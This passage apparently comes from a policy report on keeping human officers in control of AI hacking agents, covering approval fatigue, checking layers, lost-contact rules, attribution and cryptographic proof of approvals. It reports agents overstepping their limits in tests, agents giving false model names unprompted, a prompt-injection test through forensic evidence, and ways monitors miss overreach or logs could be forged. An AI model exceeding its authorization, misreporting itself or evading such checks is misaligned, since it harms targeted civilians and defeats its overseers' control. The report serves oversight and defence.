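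That is encouraging for a command that trains its officers, although the study cannot show that training caused the difference. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is doubtful because, judging by the number of trials, it may include people who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. The experiment also could not test how people respond when a machine fails to warn them. An approving officer would face that problem if an agent's request to enter a contractor's systems omitted the fact that the contractor also handles a clinic's appointments.

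### Approval fatigue

AI coding agents are a closer comparison, since they often ask the user's permission before they run a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so that number alone proves little. The company therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

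Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. An officer who could cause a diplomatic crisis should be more careful than the testers were, but may still tire over a long shift.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than others, so telling officers about the risks may not be enough to make them look closely. However, the developers reported their own habits, and heavy users may simply hear of more incidents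 and approve more requests.

Rules written in advance could spare people some of these decisions, but only if they allow or forbid an action outright. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond its task. People who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of the seven. Those who first wrote standing rules on spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data blocked about 20 percentage points less. They had set 81% of their rules to "ask", and when the assistant asked, they usually said yes. Some of the seven actions were trivial, such as phoning an airport to confirm a flight, so the blocking rates may not apply to serious decisions. A command should still settle what it can beforehand,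 for example by banning emergency call centres as targets instead of having the agent ask each time.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. They may often reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, not because they have spotted a danger, but they at least seem to have read it. Some products already ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). An officer could likewise approve entry into the contractor's network together with a plan of what the agent will do there. The agent would have to ask again before departing from the plan in a way that affects targets or severity.

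Commands can also measure attention by occasionally inserting a fake request that officers should refuse. Airport security similarly projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. If an officer approves the fake request, no agent acts on it, and the command learns that its approvals have become a formality.

### What the officer needs to see

In the 2025 campaign, operators reviewed reports that Claude had written about its own work. An officer who sees only the agent's summary can judge whether the argument makes sense, but not whether the facts are right.

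Approval requests that show only the raw command are no better. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle users' files, found uninformative approval requests in 31 of the 290 reports it examined. The requests showed the command but not its effect, and even a short, routine-looking command can run a long script that the user never sees. Similarly, an officer asked to approve "log in to the contractor's gateway" cannot tell from those words who else depends on the gateway.

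For the contractor that looks after the trade ministry's computers, a useful request would contain:

- information from a source other than the agent on who owns the network, which country it is in and who its other customers are
- the likely side effects, such as a security alarm that leads the contractor to shut down a clinic's appointments
- how confident the agent is, what that confidence rests on, and how often similar claims have proved right
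- the alternatives, including a slower route, a human source in the ministry, or giving up on the papers.

The third item needs a track record because a machine can state any level of confidence. If an agent has been "90% sure" of a hundred passwords and only sixty worked, the officer should treat its next "90%" as closer to 60%. The alternatives matter because refusal looks like the end of the operation when the only options are "approve" and "refuse". The officer should also be able to approve part of a request, such as letting the agent pass through the contractor's network but not read its email.

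More information can also make decisions worse. Dotterrer and colleagues cite research in which too much explanation overloaded the people it was meant to help. One page with the evidence attached is probably about right for a ten-minute decision. Somebody has to prepare that page. If an analyst needs an hour to check the facts behind each request, the 150 requests in the earlier example would take 150 hours of analysts' time as well as 25 hours of the officer's. A command that plans only for the officer's time will end up relying on the agent's summary.

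### When the agent cannot ask

Suppose the ministry keeps its negotiating papers on an archive network with no outside connection. Once the agent is inside, it cannot send a request and the officer cannot recall it. The rule has to specify in advance what the agent does in that situation, and there are three main options.

| Without contact, the agent | Advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | It enters nothing new and does not escalate | It may leave a system half altered, or software behind for defenders to find |
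| Continues until its approval expires | It can finish what the officer approved | Nobody can call it back if circumstances change |
| Acts on standing orders | It can respond to events the officer foresaw | The agent decides whether those events have happened |

Stopping is the safest default for anything that could cause damage, and the Modern War Institute would set a time limit for the authorization to arrive. Similarly, Anthropic says that when Claude Code runs unattended in its standard manual mode, it denies any action that needs approval unless the user has allowed it beforehand.

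For spying, stopping at once would waste many operations that an officer has already approved. Sahoo proposes a compromise in which an agent that misses a scheduled check-in may take only reversible actions until it regains contact. That would be too permissive in a foreign network, because spying is mostly reading, which the proposal counts as reversible.

A better rule would let an agent that has lost contact finish its approved copying on approved machines, but not enter another organization or move to a more severe step. It would withdraw when its approval expires. That approval should be short, because nobody can end it early. If the trade talks end on the third day of a 30-day approval, the agent may keep spying for 27 days after the operation has lost its purpose.

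Standing orders should be rare. Before an agent like the US Army's planned ECHOTRIBBLE entered an isolated network to sabotage a machine, the minister would have to approve the exact machine and effect. The agent would have to give up if the machine turned out to be doing something else. An agent should never gain freedom by losing contact, because a command would then have a reason to keep its agents out of touch.

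### A separate check on every action

An officer's decision also has to bind the agent afterwards, and agents in several tests have gone beyond their limits. The Modern War Institute argues that US policy requires human judgment but provides no mechanism to enforce it. It proposes a layer outside the AI model that controls whether each action may go ahead. For a hacking agent, the officer's authorization would become a record of approved targets, actions and dates. The layer would compare each action the agent proposed with that record and select one of four outcomes.

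| Outcome | When the layer chooses it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The target, action and date match the authorization | The agent wants to copy a file from an approved ministry machine |
| Refer to an officer | A person could approve the action but has not done so | The agent wants to enter the contractor's network |
| Hold | The layer lacks a fact it needs | The ministry's rented server may now belong to another customer |
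| Abort | The action is banned, the approval has expired or no answer came in time | The agent wants to enter an emergency call centre |

The layer would also have to look at sequences of actions. An agent might open another mailbox every few minutes, each covered by its approval, until it had read a whole ministry's email. The layer could count the mailboxes and refer the matter to an officer when the count reaches a set number.

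Coding agents already use something like this. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second AI model that checks riskier actions before they happen. It sees the user's requests and the action but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the system wrongly blocked 0.4%. It missed 17% of the cases in which an agent had really overstepped its instructions, but that figure is based on only 52 cases.

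In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A cyber command could avoid some of these mistakes by having the layer apply a formal authorization, so that it doesn't have to infer consent from a conversation. Ordinary software can check whether a machine is on the authorized list and whether the authorization has expired. An AI model would be needed only for harder questions, such as whether a command might stop a server that other people use.

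Claude Code's response to repeated refusals is also worth copying. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, the program prompts the user, or ends the run if no user is present. A hacking agent that keeps proposing unapproved machines probably cannot do its job within its authorization, so a person should decide whether to widen it or end the operation.

The layer cannot correct a bad authorization. If the officer has approved an address that belongs to a clinic, the layer may let the agent in. It is also less dependable on an isolated network, because it has to travel with the agent and run on a machine that the command does not control. The Modern War Institute would strengthen the layer by anchoring it in hardware, but a command cannot install its own hardware in a foreign ministry's archive.

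The automated check caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did, so software may well be better at noticing that the agent's 4,000th command would delete a database. The officer is there for a different job, which is to make the political judgment.

### A checklist for inspectors

Some states already inspect their own hacking. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) checks how agencies use their warrants. In its *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report*, IPCO raised concerns about differing interpretations of the categories of "thematic" warrants, which can cover a group of targets. It also found too little ministerial oversight when police hacked equipment abroad. Both problems could arise with AI agents, and an inspector can find them by comparing the files with what was actually done.

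Approval rates are harder to interpret. In 2024–25, Australian law enforcement agencies obtained 743 warrants for surveillance devices and had no applications refused, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Surveillance Devices Act 2004* report. The people issuing the warrants may have approved applications without scrutinising them, or the agencies may have dropped weak applications before submitting them. An inspector of a cyber command should therefore watch how officers decide and test the system in exercises, as well as counting refusals.

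| What the inspector does | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Compares the time of each approval with the agent's first attempt to get in | The agent tested or used a way in before anyone approved it |
| Counts each officer's requests per shift and the minutes spent on each | Decisions take seconds, or get faster as the queue grows |
| Inserts fake requests that officers should refuse | Officers approve them, especially late in a shift |
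| Asks for requests that officers refused or narrowed, and what happened next | There are none, or commanders routinely overruled the officers |
| Reads a sample of requests | All the facts come from the agent, or side effects and alternatives are missing |
| Compares the agent's stated confidence with its results | Claims marked as near certain often prove wrong |
| Has two officers list the machines that an authorization covers | Their lists differ |
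| Leaves a request unanswered in an exercise | The agent goes ahead |
| Cuts the agent's connection in an exercise | The agent enters new systems, escalates or carries on after its approval expires |
| Has a test agent propose an action outside its authorization | The checking layer allows it |
| Reviews who can change the checking layer's rules | The team running the operation can loosen them without anyone else agreeing |
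| Matches the log of the agent's actions against the approvals | The log has gaps, or shows systems that no approval covers |

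## Judging from outside whether a human was in control

A foreign ministry that finds an AI agent in its network has to work out whether a person chose the ministry as a target and approved what the agent did next. An inspector can compare the agent's log with the officers' approvals, but the ministry has only the records on its own computers and perhaps some help from an AI company, a leak or a friendly intelligence service.

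### Traces in the victim's network

The ministry first has to establish that the intruder was an AI agent. Quick adaptation is better evidence of this than speed alone, because an ordinary script is also fast and an agent can slow down. For example, an intruder might meet an unfamiliar error message and two seconds later send a new command that gets around it. A person would probably have needed longer, and a script could have done it only if its author had foreseen the error.

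Three experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) suggested two more signs that an AI is acting without human direction. One is excessive thoroughness, such as disguising all of a program's code when a human might disguise a single function. The other is using great skill for a trivial goal. Both signs are weak evidence that a state's agent acted without direction. An intelligence service can order its agent to be thorough, and it may want a file that looks unimportant for reasons the victim doesn't know.

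Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) write that current detection methods are poorly equipped to tell agents from human-directed activity or to find out under whose authority an agent acts. They expect the signs of an agent to go out of date quickly. In 2025, for example, Google found malware that prompted a Gemini model to rewrite the malware's entire code every hour.

Defenders can learn more by using decoy services. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built some that offered an intruder something valuable, such as the keys to a set of substations. To get the keys, the agent had to name its AI model and write several log entries justifying the request. The researchers compared its wording with samples from known models and picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. They also tried to identify the harness, the software that runs the model and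 carries out its commands, and picked the right one out of four in 92% of runs. One way they identified it was to leave a request unanswered and time how long the harness waited before giving up.

The names the agents gave were less reliable. In 32% of runs an agent gave at least one false model name, although nobody had told it to lie. On one decoy, 13 of the 15 models claimed at some point to be the same retired version of Claude. A victim who believed the first name in the log could easily blame the wrong model.

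The wording test needs samples from the model in question, and the collection would not include samples from a state's private model. Even a correct match does not identify the person in charge or show how closely they supervised the agent, because an officer who studies every target may be using the same model and harness as one who is asleep.

Timing can sometimes rule out a decision made on the spot. Suppose the ministry's logs show that the agent opened a file containing a telephone company's password at 14:02:07, and the company's logs show a login with that password at 14:02:11. Nobody weighed the risks of breaking into the company's network in those four seconds. But an officer may have approved the company as a target the week before, and the two victims couldn't disprove that from their logs. They would have to pool those logs even to find the four-second gap, because each has only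 one of the times.

Pauses are easier to misread. An agent that stops for 40 minutes before each new organization, and resumes only during office hours in the attacker's capital, may look as if it is waiting for permission when it is waiting for a quiet moment on the network. A service could also program the pauses to look compliant.

Attackers have planted more elaborate clues than that. The hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea put code in their malware that pointed to North Korea, but the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Planted text can also mislead the AI tools that investigators use. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) describes a test in which plain text on a disk image made a model relabel photographs it could not see.

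### What the AI company can see

When hackers use a model over the internet, the company running it receives both their instructions and the agent's replies. This let Anthropic identify where people stepped in during the 2025 Claude Code campaign. A message approving a new target, sent before the agent broke in, is much stronger evidence of a human decision than anything in the victim's network.

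An approval message is only text from a customer's account. A second program could have written "approved" after a plausible delay, and the company would have trouble telling that from a person's approval. A lack of approval messages doesn't show that no human was in control either, because the officers may have decided in a meeting and given the agent a finished list.

Other people also have to trust the company's reading of its logs. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticized Anthropic's report for leaving little room for outside validation, according to CyberScoop. The report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical details (such as internet addresses) that let other defenders look for the same intruder. Later analyses do not provide that validation. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), analyses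 Anthropic's report rather than investigating the campaign independently. A company could let a few independent researchers read the human instructions in confidence, which would test its conclusions without publishing the attackers' methods.

Attackers can also split their work between models from different companies. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a campaign against the Mexican government that combined Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. If a person gives an order through one company's model and another company's model carries it out, the second company may wrongly conclude that nobody gave an order.

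A state that runs a model on its own computers leaves no logs with any company, so evidence of this kind will mostly concern states that rent foreign models. If only those states face accusations, they have a good reason to stop renting.

### Leaks and procurement papers

Two exposed servers found in autumn 2026 held records of opposite arrangements for human control. *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes one belonging to Silent Lynx, a group that had been inside Tajikistan's railway network from at least mid-August to early October. The operator could send instructions to an AI agent from a phone, and the agent's configuration let it run some potentially destructive commands without further approval.

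The other server belonged to criminals who extort money from companies. According to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026), a person wrote a prompt for each victim and reviewed every step, while an agent carried out the intrusion. The server held 8,257 messages from 133 sessions, about 62 per session. Victims of either group would have found an intruder using stolen passwords, but that would not have told them which agent had a person checking its work.

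These records are more informative than traces in a network, but they have limits. The Silent Lynx setting is good evidence of what the agent was free to do, but it doesn't establish what the agent did. In the criminal case, the records cannot show how carefully the person read each step before approving it. Antoniuk also reports that the security company CloudSEK linked Silent Lynx to Kazakhstan with only medium confidence, and that researchers have not established any connection to the Kazakh government. Even a clear record that human approval was missing cannot be used against a state unless someone can show that the hackers worked for it.

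Approvals in a leaked log are easier to forge than actions. Investigators can compare the logged actions with victims' records, and inventing thousands that match would be hard. But someone with the genuine log could change who approved what by adding or deleting a few lines, and investigators can't check those lines against any victim's records. Leaks also come disproportionately from careless operators, who may be careless about approvals as well.

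Procurement papers, such as those for the US Army's ECHOTRIBBLE, are harder to fake because many companies see them. But they are evidence of what a state wants to buy, not of how its officers will use it. Relying on them would also penalize governments that publish their tenders and make states that buy everything in secret look better than they are.

### Intelligence

A source inside the attacker's cyber command, or an intercepted order, could settle directly whether a human was in control. Intelligence services sometimes gain similar access. The Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported in 2018 that Dutch intelligence had broken into the network of the Russian hacking group Cozy Bear in 2014, and into a security camera that showed who entered the hackers' room. A camera like that could show whether anyone was at work when an agent entered a new network, but a service would also need the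 orders to learn what those people had approved.

A government that publishes an intercepted order reveals which channel it is monitoring, and its rival can then close that channel. If the government keeps the order secret, other states have to take its word. They have reason to be wary, because the intelligence on Iraqi weapons that the United States presented to the UN Security Council in 2003 turned out to be badly wrong.

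Nayak and colleagues think an attribution standard should exclude claims based on classified evidence that the accused state cannot test. They suggest states could protect their sources by submitting evidence under seal, as international criminal courts allow. This approach is fair for a formal finding, but its two parts conflict, because the accused state can test the evidence only if its lawyers see it. Most intelligence about approvals would therefore help a government decide whether to complain privately or impose sanctions, but would seldom convince a neutral state.

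### A score for human control

Nayak and colleagues have tried to quantify the state's control over its system from public evidence. They score control from 0 to 1 on five dimensions and weight each dimension.

| Dimension | What a score of 1 requires | Weight | Volt Typhoon | Stuxnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | The state has studied how the system behaves in all the conditions it may meet | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
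| Predict | The state can list the possible targets in advance | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Override | A designated operator can stop the system at any time | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Time | Hours or more pass between the state seeing an action and the action becoming irreversible | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Audit | The state keeps a log of every action, and a body outside the unit can review it | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

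The total is the sum of each score multiplied by its weight:

- Volt Typhoon: (0.25 × 0.70) + (0.25 × 0.65) + (0.30 × 0.61) + (0.10 × 0.70) + (0.10 × 0.70) = 0.66
- Stuxnet: (0.25 × 0.60) + (0.25 × 0.55) + (0.30 × 0.29) + (0.10 × 0.35) + (0.10 × 0.30) = 0.44

The pass mark depends on the target. Nayak and colleagues imagine a system that only just satisfies the law of war. Its override score has to reach 1 − 1/R, where R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm. Each of its other scores has to reach π, the probability that the most civilian-looking of its possible targets really is civilian. The threshold is that system's total:

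threshold = (0.70 × π) + 0.30 × (1 − 1/R)

They set R at 15, so the second part is always 0.28. If π is 0.85, the threshold is 0.595 + 0.28 = 0.875. For a wholly civilian target, π is 1 and the threshold rises to 0.98. All eleven real operations they scored fall short of even the lower threshold, including Volt Typhoon, which has the highest total.

### Testing the score

The weights are illustrative, and no court has adopted a ratio of 15. It is also hard to see why a target with an 85% chance of being civilian should require a log score of exactly 0.85. But the weights are not the main problem, since varying the override weight from 0.15 to 0.45 only moves the lower threshold between 0.86 and 0.89.

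The scores are less reliable. Where public reports don't cover a dimension, the method calls for the lower score. This makes it more likely that every real operation will fall short, which is what Nayak and colleagues found, although they write that the rule works against their finding. A secret programme with excellent controls would fail because nobody outside knew about them.

They do not seem to apply the rule consistently either. Volt Typhoon gets 0.70 for audit, although they cite no source for any logs that the group's superiors kept. A zero there would reduce the total to 0.59. Industroyer2, malware aimed at Ukraine's power grid in 2022, gets an even odder 0.15 for predictability. The security company ESET found that its makers had written the details of the equipment to attack into the program, so they could evidently list its targets in advance. A score of 1 would raise its total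 from 0.19 to 0.40 and move it from last place to third.

As a check, Nayak and colleagues had three copies of a language model score the same cases from one-line summaries. The copies unsurprisingly agreed closely with each other, but they scored no real operation above 0.37. That is at least 0.29 below the published total for Volt Typhoon, a bigger gap than the one between Volt Typhoon and Stuxnet.

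Outsiders can't say how well Volt Typhoon's superiors understood its tools, how quickly they could have called off the operation or what records they kept, so it would be more honest to treat those three scores as unknown. If each could be anything from 0 to 1, the total could be anything from 0.23 to 0.88. The top of that range just clears the lower threshold, but not the one for wholly civilian targets. Volt Typhoon may well have been poorly controlled, but scoring it at 0.66 implies much more knowledge than anyone has published.

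A system can also get a good total despite a serious weakness. One with perfect scores on everything else and only 0.60 for override gets 0.88 and passes the lower threshold, even though the imagined borderline system needs 0.93 on that dimension. A state that kept no logs could get 0.90. Nayak and colleagues recognize the override problem and require a check of each dimension as well as the total. Most of the test's value comes from that check, so it is not clear what the total adds.

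Volt Typhoon's place in the sample is also doubtful, because the paper's definition of an autonomous cyber weapon excludes operations in which a person authorizes each action. Microsoft, which exposed the group in 2023, described "hands-on-keyboard activity", meaning people typing commands. Nayak and colleagues exclude the SolarWinds espionage campaign because investigators found human operators behind it, and the same reasoning should exclude Volt Typhoon. They argue that no operator reviews a set of targets continuously for five years. That may be true, but a team can stay in a network for five years while a person chooses every new machine.

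The most serious problem for a human-control rule is that none of the five dimensions measures whether a responsible person chose the target. An agent free to pick any hospital from a list of 500 could get the top score for predictability, because the list exists in advance. If it also had good logs and a reliable off switch, it could pass even the highest threshold without anyone having decided which hospital to attack.

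### What the score is good for

The five dimensions are more useful to people who can see the files. A cyber command choosing between two agents could test how quickly an operator can stop each agent and whether each agent's log survives the operation. It should set a minimum for each dimension and ignore the total score, so that an agent with good paperwork but no off switch is rejected.

An outside researcher can also use the dimensions, by publishing the five scores separately with the evidence for each, and writing "unknown" where there is none. A victim government could turn the dimensions into questions for the state it suspects, and also ask who approved the target and when, which the score doesn't cover. A refusal to answer would prove little, since states rarely discuss their spying. But if the suspected state replied that an officer had approved the telephone company as a target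 at 14:02:09, two seconds after the agent found the password, the victims could use their own logs to show that the approval was worthless.

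## Proving compliance without revealing the operation

A state whose officers approve every target may want others to believe it. For any one intrusion, it has to show that a responsible person authorized the specific target and step before the agent acted. But it will usually want to hide the target, its methods and how many operations it runs, and often its own involvement.

Most work on verifying AI agreements deals with what states build. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, focuses on the specialized chips that AI development needs. *Toward Algorithmic Disarmament* proposes ways for international monitors to check whether a model complies with humanitarian constraints without seeing its owner's secrets. Neither would help much to verify a human-control rule, because inspecting a chip or a model can't show whether an officer approved a ministry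 as a target. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* includes logs among the things states might share for inspection, with privacy protections, which is closer to what such a rule needs. The most relevant proposal is older and comes from the campaign against autonomous weapons.

### The 2013 proposal

Gubrud and Altmann (2013) wrote *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who want limits on military robots. They argued that inspectors cannot confirm that a remotely controlled drone is unable to attack by itself, because it may need only a software change to do so. They therefore proposed checking, after an attack, that a person had ordered it. A year later, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014) argued that states may be able to verify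 human control even if they cannot verify the absence of autonomy.

Under their plan, the operator's console would record what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes identifying the operator and the commander. The state would keep this record. A "glass box", a device with a published design, would calculate a hash of the record and store the hash with the time. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash. An international organization would collect the hashes during inspections. If it later had doubts about an attack, it could ask for the record, compute the hash again and check whether the two hashes matched.

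A second glass box on the weapon would record when the weapon fired. The time recorded at the console would have to be earlier, because the order had to come before the firing.

Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, adds that before checking a record, the organization should wait until it no longer matters to the fighting, probably some months but not much more than a year. The organization would choose attacks to check at random, or because something looked wrong, such as a reaction too fast for a person. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armed forces already record remote-controlled attacks, but says possible ways of cheating still need systematic study.

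The console half of this plan suits hacking well, because officers approve targets on their own command's computers. But the weapon half requires a sealed box, which a command cannot install in a target such as a foreign ministry. The nearest substitute is a gateway at the command that all the agent's instructions pass through, but this would not work for an agent on an isolated network.

### From an approval to a published code

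Suppose an officer approves entry into the contractor that looks after a trade ministry's computers. The command could commit itself to that approval in four steps:

1. The officer completes a record that states the target, the permitted step, the limits, the end date, the approver and the time, and signs it with a secret digital key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.
2. A computer adds a random 32-byte number to the signed record and hashes the two together.
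3. The computer hashes the day's codes together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one code is left. With 4,096 records this takes 12 rounds. Cryptographers call the structure a Merkle tree and the last code its root.
4. The command publishes the root each day in a place where many other people will keep copies.

The root is a cryptographic commitment. It fixes the content of every record in the tree without revealing any of them.

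To prove the approval later, the command gives an inspector the record, its random number and 12 further hashes, one for each round. The inspector uses them to recalculate the root and compares it with the published one. At 32 bytes each, the 12 hashes come to 384 bytes. The inspector learns nothing about the contents of the other 4,095 records.

Signed approvals for AI agents already exist in commerce. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, a shopper signs a "mandate" that sets out what an agent may buy, so a seller can check that the shopper agreed. A hacking command's gateway could check an officer's signature in much the same way before letting the agent act.

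#### Why the random number matters

Nobody can reverse a hash, but an outsider can guess the record and check whether its hash matches. A record with fixed fields is fairly easy to guess. Ten thousand organizations, seven steps and the 1,440 minutes of a day make about 100 million combinations, which an ordinary computer could try in minutes. The signature makes guessing harder, but signatures are not designed to hide what someone signed, and with many kinds, anyone who later stole the officer's key could recreate the signature. A random 32-byte number prevents guessing because it has too many possible values to try.

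The command has to store the random numbers as carefully as the records, because it cannot open a commitment without them. The rule should therefore treat a lost number as a failure to produce the approval.

#### Why the tree should always be the same size

The number of hashes in a proof reveals roughly how many records the tree holds. A tree of 40 records needs six hashes and a tree of 3,000 needs 12. A rival who received one proof from a quiet day and one from the week before a war could tell that the command had become much busier. Filling every unused place in the tree with a random dummy keeps all proofs the same length. The command should also put records in random positions, since a record in place 37 would otherwise suggest that at least 36 came before it. It should publish a root even on days when nobody approves anything.

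A tree with 4,096 places would rarely fill up. If each officer handled at most 20 requests a shift, filling it would take 205 officer shifts in a day.

#### Proving that the approval came first

A root published at midnight proves only that the record existed by midnight. If the agent broke into the contractor at nine in the morning, an officer could sign the approval at five in the afternoon and backdate it. The command could instead publish a root every ten minutes and have the gateway block the agent until the root covering its approval was public. The added wait would average about five minutes, and the 144 roots published each day would take up less than five kilobytes. An outsider would still need a reliable time for the break-in, probably from the victim's logs.

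### A working design for nuclear warheads

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes the closest design anyone has built. Each warhead has a "passport", and whenever someone moves, repairs or dismantles the warhead, its owner sends the other country a commitment to a new entry. Each entry contains the root of the previous one, so the owner cannot change an old entry without breaking the chain. At agreed intervals, the other country can pick a commitment and ask to see particular fields, such as the location. The team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

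A hacking operation could also have a passport, a record that would begin with the ministry's approval and then list the contractor, the cloud company and each renewal. Perry and Zhukov hash every field separately with its own random value, so the owner can reveal one field and keep the rest hidden. Revealing one field of an eight-field record takes three more hashes, or 96 bytes. Without the separate random values, someone could work out a hidden field that has only seven possible steps by trying all seven.

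Opening a field can reveal information that the field itself does not contain. In the warhead scheme, an inspector who learns that an entry was a repair can infer that the warhead was in the same place at the previous entry. In the hacking case, revealing the link from the contractor back to an earlier approval would show that the operation already had another target, and roughly since when. The command should open links only to people who are allowed to see the whole chain.

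The design also allows exceptions. In one example, a blizzard delays a Russian warhead train by a day, which breaks the agreed limit on travel time. Russia cannot prove that it followed the rule, so it flags the entry as an exception and reveals the reason. The United States then accepts the explanation or refers it to a joint commission. An agent that strayed into an unapproved network would need the same kind of entry, because a system that accepted only records of full compliance would encourage officers to leave accidents out.

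Because neither country trusts the other's hash function, the design uses an American one and a Russian one side by side. A cheater would have to defeat both to swap one record for another. Using two functions would double the size of the proof for 4,096 records to 768 bytes. It does less to protect secrecy, because a leak through either function could be enough to expose a record.

Secrecy also has to last, because a rival can store today's roots and attack them in thirty years. Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, suggest commitments that hide their contents even from someone with unlimited computing power. But a state with enough computing power could open such a commitment to a different record from the one it sealed. For spying, that risk is probably worth accepting, because the secrets may stay sensitive for decades and most challenges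 would come much sooner.

### What other tools could add

#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A command can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince others that its sealed records meet a condition without opening any of them. It could prove, for instance, that each of the 4,096 places holds either a dummy or a record signed with an authorized approver's key, that no approval lasts longer than 30 days and that no target is on the banned list. Frankle and colleagues developed a similar system for secret court orders in the United States. It lets a police agency prove that its request for someone's data matches one of the orders judges issued in the past month, without revealing which one.

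The best-known precedent in arms control is *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston. It proposes a way for an inspector to confirm that an object is a real warhead without seeing its design, which the owner must keep secret. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the idea with a game in which Alice claims that two cups hold the same number of marbles but will not reveal the number. She prepares two buckets, each containing 100 marbles minus that number, and Bob chooses which cup to empty into which bucket. If Alice is honest, both buckets end up with 100 marbles, so Bob learns that the cups match but not how many marbles they held.

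The warhead version uses neutrons instead of marbles. The owner secretly loads two sets of detectors with the "negative" of an image of a reference warhead, and the inspector chooses which set to use on the reference and which on the object under test. If the two objects match, the image and its negative cancel out and leave nothing to see. An owner who prepares a special negative for a fake has a 50% chance of being caught in each round, because the inspector may use that negative on the reference instead. Glaser (2015) gives 50% confidence after one round and 95% after five. The exact figure for five rounds is slightly higher, since a cheat has a 1 in 32 chance of passing them all.

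In the warhead test, the inspector measures a physical object, and a fake produces the wrong image. The comparison with hacking fails because an approval exists only as a record that the state wrote. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the record meets the rule, but the proof will be just as valid if an officer entered the wrong target.

These proofs also take time to produce. In Perry and Zhukov's tests, one took about 37 minutes to prepare and 23 milliseconds to check. Making every approval wait for a proof would take too long, but the command could publish the commitment at once and the proof later. A hash function designed for such proofs would greatly reduce the computation they need.

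#### Secure hardware

A sealed chip could hold the officer's key, keep the time and block any command without a matching approval. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a paper from the European think tank cep, discusses the related idea of a standard layer of constraints in military AI systems that an outside body could audit. It warns that the owner might switch the layer off after the audit.

Each side would also suspect the other's equipment. According to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), the country under inspection has a good opportunity to tamper with the equipment while certifying it, possibly without the inspector present. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, inspectors mainly checked that the neutron detectors responded to a test source and did little to look for software tampering. A chip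 inside a cyber command would be far more complex than a neutron counter. China would have good reason to think that an American chip was spying on it, and the United States to think that a Chinese chip was designed to send false reports.

Even a chip that both sides trusted would control only the agents connected to it. A service could run other agents on ordinary computers in another building.

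#### A trusted third party

A neutral state or an international body could hold the hashes, as Gubrud and Altmann proposed. This would be fairly safe, because a thief would get only "strings of gibberish". Altmann thinks that even before there is a treaty, a trusted intermediary could keep the hashes and confirm, when asked, that a record was genuine.

Somebody still has to read the record and decide whether it satisfies the rule. *Smart treaties* (2025) finds that even agreements enforced automatically by software would need a trusted third party to arbitrate. A central archive of approvals would attract spies, as an archive of weapon reviews would, so it would be safer for a few cleared inspectors to read a record in the state's own building and take away only a yes or a no. It would be hard to find inspectors whom both governments trusted, and no body of such inspectors exists for state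 hacking.

### Operations that nobody logs

The simplest way to cheat is to keep an operation out of the log. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that no technology can force a log to match events in the real world. Their system relies partly on the police and technology companies reporting each other. If the two collude, it relies on a judge to notice the missing entries when the evidence reaches court. State hacking lacks this last check, because documents stolen from a ministry never reach a court.

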